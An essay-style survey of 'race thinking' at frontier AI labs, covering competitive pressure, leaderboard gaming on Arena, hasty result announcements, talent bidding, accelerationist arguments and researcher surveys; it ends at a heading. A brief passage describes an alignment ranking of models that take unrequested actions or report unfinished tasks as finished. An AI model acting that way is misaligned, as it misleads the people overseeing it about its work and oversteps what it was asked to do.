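# Race thinking among AI engineers and its effect on safety decisions

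## What race thinking is and where it came from

Race thinking is the belief among people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that they are competing to reach a goal first, together with the habits and expectations that have grown up around that belief. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The belief matters most at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Critics worry that it makes developers careless. Others answer that the competition is real, and that developers who talk of a race are only describing their situation.

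Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab is testing a nearly ready model for dangerous capabilities. One result leaves it unclear whether the model could help a novice break into a company's network. Two more weeks of testing would probably settle it, but a rival lab is about to release its own model. The engineer has to decide whether to ask for the two weeks. A choice like this, which trades speed against caution, is a safety decision.

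She might keep quiet for quite different reasons. Customers may leave for the rival, and revenue with them. That is competitive pressure: the material cost of being slower than others, in customers, funding, staff or influence. Or she may hate the thought of that particular lab winning, even if two weeks would cost her employer almost nothing. That is rivalry, competition with a particular opponent whose success feels like one's own loss, beyond what is materially at stake. She may also expect her colleagues to think less of her for asking. Where developers share the expectation that speed and winning earn respect and that delay needs an excuse, they have a racing norm. Race framing is the language all this tends to come in, the description of AI development as a contest in which being first matters most. (A person can use the language without feeling any rivalry, and can feel the pressure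 without ever using the language.)

These cases look the same from outside, since the engineer says nothing and the model ships, but they call for different remedies. If competitive pressure alone explains the haste, changing the culture would change little. A lab full of modest, unhurried people would face the same customers and investors, and would either hurry or lose ground. The remedy would have to reduce the pressure itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveys legal reforms of this kind, which would let competing labs test each other's models, or agree to pause at a danger threshold, with less fear of antitrust action. If norms and rivalry also contribute to the haste, easier remedies are possible, such as changing whom a lab promotes and what its leaders praise. Whether culture adds anything to the effect of incentives is still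 in dispute.

### States, companies, individuals

People use the word "race" for contests between states, between companies and between individuals, and they easily shift from one meaning to another. Among states, the contest is mainly between the United States and China. Lawfare reports that the White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance". Companies compete for customers, investors and a small pool of researchers. Individuals compete for credit, and some want to be first.

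Race thinking among engineers operates at the level of companies and individuals, who decide how long to test. They mostly cite the contest between states as a reason for their decisions, and it can be a convenient one. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. According to the same article, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, have voiced AGI ambitions, though they have a fraction of the money that US companies have. Still, an engineer who skips a test "because of China" may be relying on a picture of China that nobody at the company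 has checked.

### From the Charter to the Brin memo

Some of the race talk came from people who feared AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that nobody bases US car policy on "winning the car race" against China, and asks why AI should be different. Part of his answer is that transhumanists, people who expect technology to remake the human condition, had a special reason to talk about a race. If an AI that does not share human aims could destroy humanity, companies that care about this danger might want to build AI that powerful before companies that do not. He thinks others picked up the phrase without asking what it committed them to.

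Similar reasoning appears in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Yet under the next heading OpenAI gave a reason to take part in the race. It committed itself to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

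The promise also depends on judging whether the other project is safety-conscious. Rivalry seems likely to distort that judgement, because people who have spent years trying to beat a lab are not well placed to concede that it takes safety seriously.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later restated the clause as a pledge to assist other organizations "instead of racing with them". It also described a cap on shareholders' earnings, meant to give the company less reason to pursue profit without limit and deploy something catastrophic. At least then, OpenAI regarded both the wish to win and the pursuit of profit as dangerous.

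ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red", and Google was moving teams "to help develop and release new A.I. prototypes and products", according to a New York Times report quoted in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. The threat was to Google's search business (SiliconANGLE, *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot*, 2022). Google had held back a chatbot of its own. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would probably have launched a few months later "in a different world", because the product "still had a lot of issues at that time" (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, 2025). Competitive pressure seems enough to explain Google's alarm, without any special culture, because the company had the most profitable search engine in the world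 and saw a substitute for it.

In December 2025, Altman declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3. He postponed advertising and some other projects to free people to improve ChatGPT, and Goldman reports no cut in safety testing. A company can evidently respond urgently to a competitor without taking time from safety work.

In February 2025, Google's cofounder Sergey Brin sent the company's Gemini researchers a memo that went beyond business. The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* printed it in full. "Competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot," Brin wrote. He called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and said that people who did the bare minimum were demoralizing everyone else. He put coding ability above everything because he expected AGI to come "with takeoff, when the AI improves itself". Researchers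 call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Under his last heading, "No punting", Brin complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (a punt is a refusal or an evasive answer) and said the company could not "keep building nanny products".

In the memo, Brin explicitly uses race framing, promotes a racing norm and complains about safeguards. The Verge read the complaint as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails. That may be right, but wanting fewer pointless refusals is compatible with careful testing for serious dangers, which Brin did not mention. He held no formal role beyond a seat on the board. Even on office attendance, the memo did not change Google's official policy, according to the Times report that Fortune cites. Still, a founder's opinion is influential without a job title,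 and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since called Brin's hands-on return "fantastic" (Fortune, 2026). The memo is therefore good evidence that somebody powerful was promoting the norm, but weak evidence that the researchers adopted it and no evidence that any safeguard was removed as a result.

### Does the talk itself do harm?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that people should worry about describing AI development as a race, as well as about an actual race. The dangers they named included incentives to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what researchers could do about these dangers, and looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

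How could a description make anyone less careful? Hagendorff, taking up their argument in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), suggests one route: once people think of themselves as racing, ethical considerations start to look like impediments, and they drop them. He adds that racing hardens the sense of an in-group and an out-group. Race talk, on his account, makes technical precautions less likely whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Another route runs through the opponent. If each side hears the other announce a race, each has better reason to run. The contributors to a set of Cambridge essays, which Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes, locate the power of the framing in this ability to become self-fulfilling, more than in its accuracy. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a US–China race to decisive advantage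 a "dangerous fiction", in a phrase that Transformer quotes. (The author of that article is his co-author, so the two do not count as independent voices.)

One objection is that race talk merely describes real incentives. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly concede this, saying that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, with industry groups competing for scarce talent. The financial stakes have grown enormously since then. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, money that will have to be earned back. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) traces much of the danger to competitive pressures on companies and states, and compares the result to the nuclear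 arms race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a sharper, game-theoretic version of the reply in order to attack it. Two actors can each race or go slowly. From best to worst, each actor's preferences are to race while the other goes slowly, for both to go slowly, for both to race, and to go slowly while the other races. Racing is therefore better for each actor whatever the other does, so both race, and both end up worse off than if both had gone slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it is the true situation, an engineer who says "we have to race" is describing the incentives accurately.

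Some writers question whether AI development is really an arms race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing has less upside than its advocates suppose and makes the opponent more likely to race too. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that even if people are racing, and say they are, this does not show that going fast is in their own interest. An essay in Time says that whether racing makes sense depends on factors including how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. One side can win a classic arms race, but in AI development the winner may be the AI rather than any of the developers.

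Developers have to guess these quantities, and race talk can influence their guesses. Even the usual definition of a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower safety because the others do, includes a belief. Askell and colleagues, whom Felstead quotes, describe a situation in which "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate". The argument that the incentives are real is therefore strongest for ordinary commerce, where a lab can lose customers to a faster rival however anyone describes the competition. It is much weaker for the "final race to AGI", where the prize, the finishing line and the penalty for second place are all conjecture.

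### How far "subculture" is the right word

The Brin memo reads like a document from a subculture, a group with its own norms, but the same labs also employ many people who fear the race. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Staff accused management of putting the drive to win above safety, according to the summary in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). In Mills's article, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current lab employees, describes a continuous argument inside the companies: "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Employees who talk to reporters or invite a critic to speak are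 hardly a random sample, but some have gone further and publicly called for pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier development.

So "subculture" works better as a name for a set of expectations that people work under, including people who dislike them, than for a group of true believers who fill the labs. A norm can survive much private doubt as long as each doubter thinks the others are keen. On the reasoning Alexander describes, even someone who is frightened of AI has a motive to race if they trust their own lab more than its competitors.

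### What the evidence has to establish

Race thinking can affect safety only if competitive pressure or rivalry produces a racing norm, the norm changes what an individual engineer judges reasonable, that judgement changes a safety decision, and the decision changes an outcome.

The norm might have an origin other than the race. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, remarked that computer science had no culture of using its publications to evaluate the possible harms of new technologies. An engineer from such a field might skip the two weeks of testing even at a lab with no competitors. To attribute the norm to the race, one would want to see it strengthen when a rival gets close and weaken when the rival falls behind.

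The norm then has to affect somebody's judgement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes the warning that market competition or an arms race "could encourage programmers to loosen restraints", but only as a possibility. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reviewed the many theoretical arguments that competition breeds unsafe development and concluded that direct empirical evidence "remains limited". Leaders' memos cannot fill that gap without testimony from the people who received them, or experiments that vary the rivalry and hold the money fixed.

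A change in an engineer's judgement may not change the decision. She may ask for her two weeks and a manager may refuse, or she may keep quiet and a cautious manager may insist on them anyway. Competitive pressure can also affect decisions without a racing norm, as when an executive sets a release date based on sales figures. A well-documented case of a rushed release therefore supports the claim that competition affects safety decisions, but it doesn't show whether culture played any part.

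The last link, from decision to outcome, is hard to show, since most skipped tests would have found nothing. Goldman recalls Google's embarrassment when, as it was catching up with OpenAI, its AI Overviews feature advised users to eat glue and rocks. We can't attribute that failure to hurry without knowing what two more weeks of testing would have caught, because a search feature can go wrong even after patient testing.

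## How labs and engineers compete for status in public

If AI developers share a racing norm, it should show in what earns them praise and what embarrasses them. Much of this is public. Labs boast about rankings, rush to publish results, mock each other and bid for each other's staff, and outsiders can tell when nearly all of it happened. This evidence is limited because people behave differently in front of an audience. A researcher who gloats over a competitor on X may still be patient when deciding how long to test a model.

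### Leaderboards

The best-known ranking of chatbots is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the votes become a ranking. Averaging each model's win rate would flatter models that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes together. On Arena's scale the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores, R_A and R_B:

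P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means winning ten votes out of eleven, but the gaps at the top are tiny. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, two points ahead of tenth place. By the formula, Carbon would win about 53 of every 100 votes between the two models. A lab that celebrates first place often has only a slightly better than even chance of winning a vote against a close rival.

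When the gaps are this small, a little gaming can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues audited data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that some labs were entering many unreleased variants under aliases, looking at the scores, and publishing only the variant they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for images. Picking the highest of several noisy scores raises the expected result even when the variants are equally good. To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

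The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in the simulation arbitrarily, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. Arena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new visitors vote.

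Arena seems right that new votes will correct a score that was due to pure luck. But they won't remove a real difference between variants, and a lab that keeps whichever variant Arena's visitors prefer is selecting for their taste. Arena replied that helping labs find their best model is "a good thing". The programmer Simon Willison found the reply disappointing because it didn't address the incentive to cherry-pick. Labs can also train on the prompts that visitors type. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the gain may not carry over to the live ranking. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking,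 as they disclose, and Arena sells evaluations to labs that it ranks.

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 in April 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. The public could not download that version. In a statement that Willison also reprinted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

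Yann LeCun, one of the most influential researchers in the field, discussed the episode in an interview as he left Meta to found his own company. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole group. LeCun had his own quarrels with Meta by then, but Arena's statement and the 32nd place support his main point. A high rank mattered enough for people to bend the rules, and getting caught damaged their standing far more than an honest middling score would have. The affair made Meta's advertising less accurate, but nothing in it shows that Meta tested Llama 4 any less for dangerous capabilities.

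Arena's ranking matters more commercially in late 2026 than ever. The company reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*), and its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, but part of that valuation reflects distrust of scores. Labs had found that their models could do well on a benchmark by adapting to its rules without having the matching ability (IT之家, 2026, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*).

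Arena has also started to rank models on alignment, measured by whether they take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or report unfinished tasks as finished. OpenAI's models did best in the preliminary table, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The ranking gives labs a different way to gain prestige, through a model's restraint. Labs could game it the same way, by testing many variants and keeping the one that scores best.

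### First to announce

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's Alexander Wei posted his lab's result on X on Saturday 19 July. Google waited until Monday, when it could announce a score that the Olympiad had certified, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

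The labs then disagreed about what the organizers had asked for, and Willison collected both accounts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the Olympiad's board had originally asked all labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that a board member had asked his team only to wait until after the award ceremony, "a request we happily honored". An Olympiad coordinator disputed Brown's account and told an X user that OpenAI had announced early, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025). Google then brought its announcement forward. Harmonic, a smaller company, kept to the agreed date of 28 July.

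In its haste, OpenAI skipped the official marking. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* reports an argument by Google's Thang Luong that nobody could claim a gold-medal performance without using the organizers' marking guidelines. The argument suited him because Google had the official marks, but he was right that OpenAI did not. Sales are also an unlikely reason for the hurry, since OpenAI did not plan to release the model for "many months" and a two-day lead could hardly win it customers. Publicity does help a lab recruit and raise money, but the wish to be first looks like the simpler explanation. This is one of the few cases where the material stakes were low enough for that wish to stand out.

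Three months later an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Weil deleted the post, Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and LeCun mocked it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. One message to Bloom beforehand would have prevented all this. (Mathematicians including Terence Tao thought a good literature search was useful in itself, but nobody at OpenAI had tried to announce one.)

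A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI had warned at the outset that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics. Mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

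Three withdrawals among 722 papers is a rate of 0.4%, which would be respectable for human authors. That rate is a lower limit, because one day is very little time to read 722 papers. OpenAI could have released the papers in batches as specialists finished reviewing them. That would have made a smaller headline, but it would also have delayed several hundred correct results for people who could use them.

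In August 2026, some mathematicians accused OpenAI of breaking their field's norms with an earlier set of results. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its work and would make "small updates" to the paper within the week, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), mentions that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. That date matters only to the question of who got there first. But scientists have quarrelled over priority for centuries without any race to AGI, so wanting to be first does not by itself prove that AI labs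 have an unusual culture. Speed also did little damage here, since OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and other researchers posted simpler ones within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

### Do public contests correct themselves?

These cases support a fairly benign view of rivalry. Competitors read each other's claims looking for mistakes, so an error that would go unnoticed for years in an obscure journal is found almost at once. One of OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts had the date 18 September in its title. The flaw therefore lasted eighteen days inside OpenAI and about one day in public. Bloom corrected the Erdős claim quickly, and within days of the Llama 4 launch anyone could compare the released Maverick with the version on the leaderboard.

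The correction works because outsiders can inspect the proof or model. It was much slower where they could not. Labs were testing private variants on Arena for months before people at Cohere noticed that their own model was getting few votes, asked why in November 2024, and learned of the practice. Their paper came out the following April. Labs' tests for dangerous capabilities are much more like the hidden variants than the published proofs, because nobody outside a lab can spot a mistake in a test that the lab never ran. The harm an error does before it is corrected also matters. OpenAI can withdraw a faulty manuscript after some wasted reading, but a company cannot take back model weights it has released for download.

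So the public record supports the claim that haste sometimes displaces checking, in three or four well-documented cases. All of them concern scores and theorems. To get from there to safety decisions, one has to assume that people who skip one sort of check will skip the other, and they may not. An engineer could easily be careless about a boast and careful about a bioweapons test. (A spectacular demonstration might add to the danger in another way, by convincing competitors that they have fallen behind.)

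### Feuds and timed releases

Labs often release products within days of each other. Google's Gemini took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and a new Gemini took it back on 21 November. Since a model takes far longer than a week to develop, Singh and colleagues infer that Google had been testing several variants at once. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o on 13 May that year, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Such timing becomes a safety concern when a lab sets its release date to beat a competitor's and has to fit its testing in before then. A lab that holds back a finished product to overshadow a competitor's event loses no testing time.

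The labs' public remarks about each other range from courteous to contemptuous. After the Olympiad, Brown congratulated Google's team on its parallel success. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called the same achievement "borderline trivial for AI", although *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that his own Grok 4 had scored only 11.9%. In February 2026, as OpenAI was preparing to put advertising into ChatGPT, Anthropic bought Super Bowl advertisements mocking advertising in chatbots. Altman replied on X that he had laughed, then called the campaign dishonest.

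Some of this is ordinary marketing, similar to that between Coca-Cola and Pepsi. The material stakes in the advertising quarrel were also large, so it is weak evidence of rivalry in the strict sense. Rivalry is still plausible because of the personal history. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and people who have left a company over how it was run, or watched colleagues do so, have reasons besides market share to want to be proved right.

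The labs also compete over which of them is the responsible one. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety policy, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought fit poorly with its principles, including its public comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length on X, in a post reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei agreed that the company could have handled some of the items better, including that comment. But he defended the strategy behind the comment, which he calls a race to the top: a lab shows that responsible development is possible, and its example raises standards across the industry. He wrote that this works far better if the company doing it is "at the frontier". He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as adopting strong safeguards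 against biological misuse and supporting a California AI law when regulation was unpopular.

The argument is serious, and the costs he lists were real. But anyone who wants the careful lab to get there first, for the reason Alexander gives, can count nearly anything that keeps the company ahead as a contribution to safety. Staying ahead contributes to safety only if competitors copy the safeguards, and Amodei's sincerity does not show that they do.

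### Bidding for researchers

Meta responded to its Llama 4 embarrassment by paying roughly $14–15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and putting Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. LeCun, who formally had to report to Wang, later publicly called him "inexperienced", according to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*.

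Meta then went after other labs' researchers. In June 2025 Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, wrote on X that they had received no such bonuses. Whether or not it was true, the figure helped both companies' reputations, because it made OpenAI's staff look extremely valuable and Meta look hard to compete with. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo obtained by Wired that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and Altman told them that missionaries would beat mercenaries.

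Chen's comparison of losing researchers to a burglary is about the clearest expression of rivalry in this record. But researchers take valuable knowledge with them when they leave, so competitive pressure would have made OpenAI fight to keep them regardless of how anyone felt.

Engineers who own shares in a lab have a financial interest in its winning, and two extra weeks of testing are unlikely to raise the share price. But the bidding for talent also gives the most sought-after researchers a bargaining power that few safety engineers in other industries have had. A researcher whom four companies want can leave if her manager brushes aside her concerns, and have another job within days. Not all researchers move for money, either. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025), published just before that summer's bidding, that 80% of Anthropic's recruits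 were still there after two years, compared with 64% of Meta's, even though Meta had at least as much money.

Who joins and leaves a lab may affect its staff's attitude to racing more than loyalty does. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between his company and OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." If the most worried people leave, and others with the same worries never apply, the average employee becomes more comfortable with speed without anybody changing their mind. From outside, this would look the same as staff coming to accept racing as normal, and telling the two apart would require following the same people's views over several years.

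### "Decels" and the case for speed

On X, people who want slower AI development may be called "decels", short for decelerationists. The word comes from effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, a movement that formed there in 2022 around a few pseudonymous accounts. The best known was "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and went on to found a computing company. The movement's name is a parody of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many people in AI safety came.

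There are arguments behind the jokes. The founders start with physics. They describe life and civilization as processes that capture energy and use it to grow more complex, and conclude that people should help this growth along, with AI as its next stage. This is the weakest part, because a tendency in nature is not in itself a reason to want more of it. Their political argument is better. They say that a body with the power to slow AI down would have enormous power over everyone else, and that many competing developers are safer than a few licensed ones. But even if concentrated power is dangerous, competition may not protect against an accident that any one of the competitors could cause.

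Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that people will die if AI is slowed, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. On the most generous assumption about the benefits, advanced AI would prevent every death. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay would then mean the deaths of about 0.75% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is still worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If future generations count too, the threshold falls almost to zero. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

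Much of the disagreement between accelerationists and their opponents is therefore about the size of the risk from AI. Someone who puts it at one in ten thousand should want to hurry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and on his figure a year's pause would only have to remove about a thirteenth of the danger to be worthwhile. A "decel" may share the values of the person mocking them and differ only in their estimate of the risk. Mockery is a poor way to find out whose estimate is better, and it may discourage people from stating theirs.

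It is unclear how far the mockery reaches into the labs. Its most visible users have been investors, founders and anonymous accounts, and having "e/acc" in a profile doesn't show that someone has trained a model. The senior people who spoke up in September 2026 did not sound intimidated. Hubinger gave his estimate in a post supporting Coxon, the colleague who had just denounced their employer, though he added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. In the same week Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Two days later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Evidently a chief scientist can argue for caution in public while his company continues to achieve firsts. A junior engineer who wants two more weeks of testing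 has less status to draw on, and her request will not appear on X.

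## What developers say in surveys and open letters

Most people who build AI never post about it. Researchers can use surveys to ask them all the same question and estimate how many share a racing norm and how many object to it, but the large surveys have mostly reached people outside the frontier labs. The best evidence about lab employees is a letter that more than a thousand of them signed in July 2026, though a signature is harder to interpret than a survey answer.

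### How fast do researchers want to go?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues describe what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from 165,226 who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. In June and July 2024, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 of the completed questionnaires. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, but the analysed answers came from only 4.3% of those invited.

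Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, which leaves about three in ten in between. These figures don't measure how many people hold a racing norm, because someone can want AI quickly for the sake of new medicines without caring who builds it, and someone else can want the whole field to slow down but feel that their own lab must not.

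O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a smaller survey, whose 475 respondents belonged to a scientific society called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. The wording probably raised that figure, since few people would openly support an unacceptable risk.

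Of the 4,260 researchers, 51% thought AGI inevitable. This group was much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, as their greatest worry (5%, against 1% of the rest). The combination fits Alexander's point that people who fear powerful AI may want to build it first. But the people who named these worries may not be the ones who wanted speed, since the other 95% of believers in inevitability could account for all the enthusiasm for it.

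Respondents also wrote down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Karanam, the team's main coder, sorted thousands of these answers by hand. The resulting list has no category for racing or for competition between labs. The nearest categories are the profit motive (3.2% of answers), technology companies (2.1%), speed (1.6%) and geopolitics (0.2%), which together cover at most 7.1%. Malicious use alone accounts for 10.6%. However, a race is usually a cause of harm rather than the harm itself, so a researcher who gave misuse as their one worry may well think that competition makes misuse more likely.

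Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' real-world effects. If engineers at the labs agree, they have a respectable reason to ask for more testing. But agreeing with a principle on a questionnaire is easy, and O'Donovan and colleagues report no results on whether respondents could act on it by raising a concern with a manager or delaying a launch.

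Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), separates engineers from academics and AI safety researchers. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 4.71, while engineers and academics each averaged between 3.7 and 4. Engineers therefore also say they favor caution, though less strongly than safety researchers. Yet 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. An engineer who holds both views could support safety testing in general and still find another two weeks of it excessive.

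Katja Grace, who leads a competing survey, criticizes the O'Donovan survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own 2023 survey, and says O'Donovan and colleagues report no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, which arises when people who reply differ from people who don't. Her criticism seems fair, and O'Donovan and colleagues concede that some self-selection is likely. They think her survey was badly framed because it asked researchers to put a probability on human extinction.

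The makeup of the sample is a bigger problem for anyone interested in frontier labs. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations. The other 23%, about 980 people, came from all of industry and the public sector, so frontier lab staff were probably a small part of the sample. Respondents also answered in mid-2024, well before Brin's memo.

### What a panel of experts thought of competition

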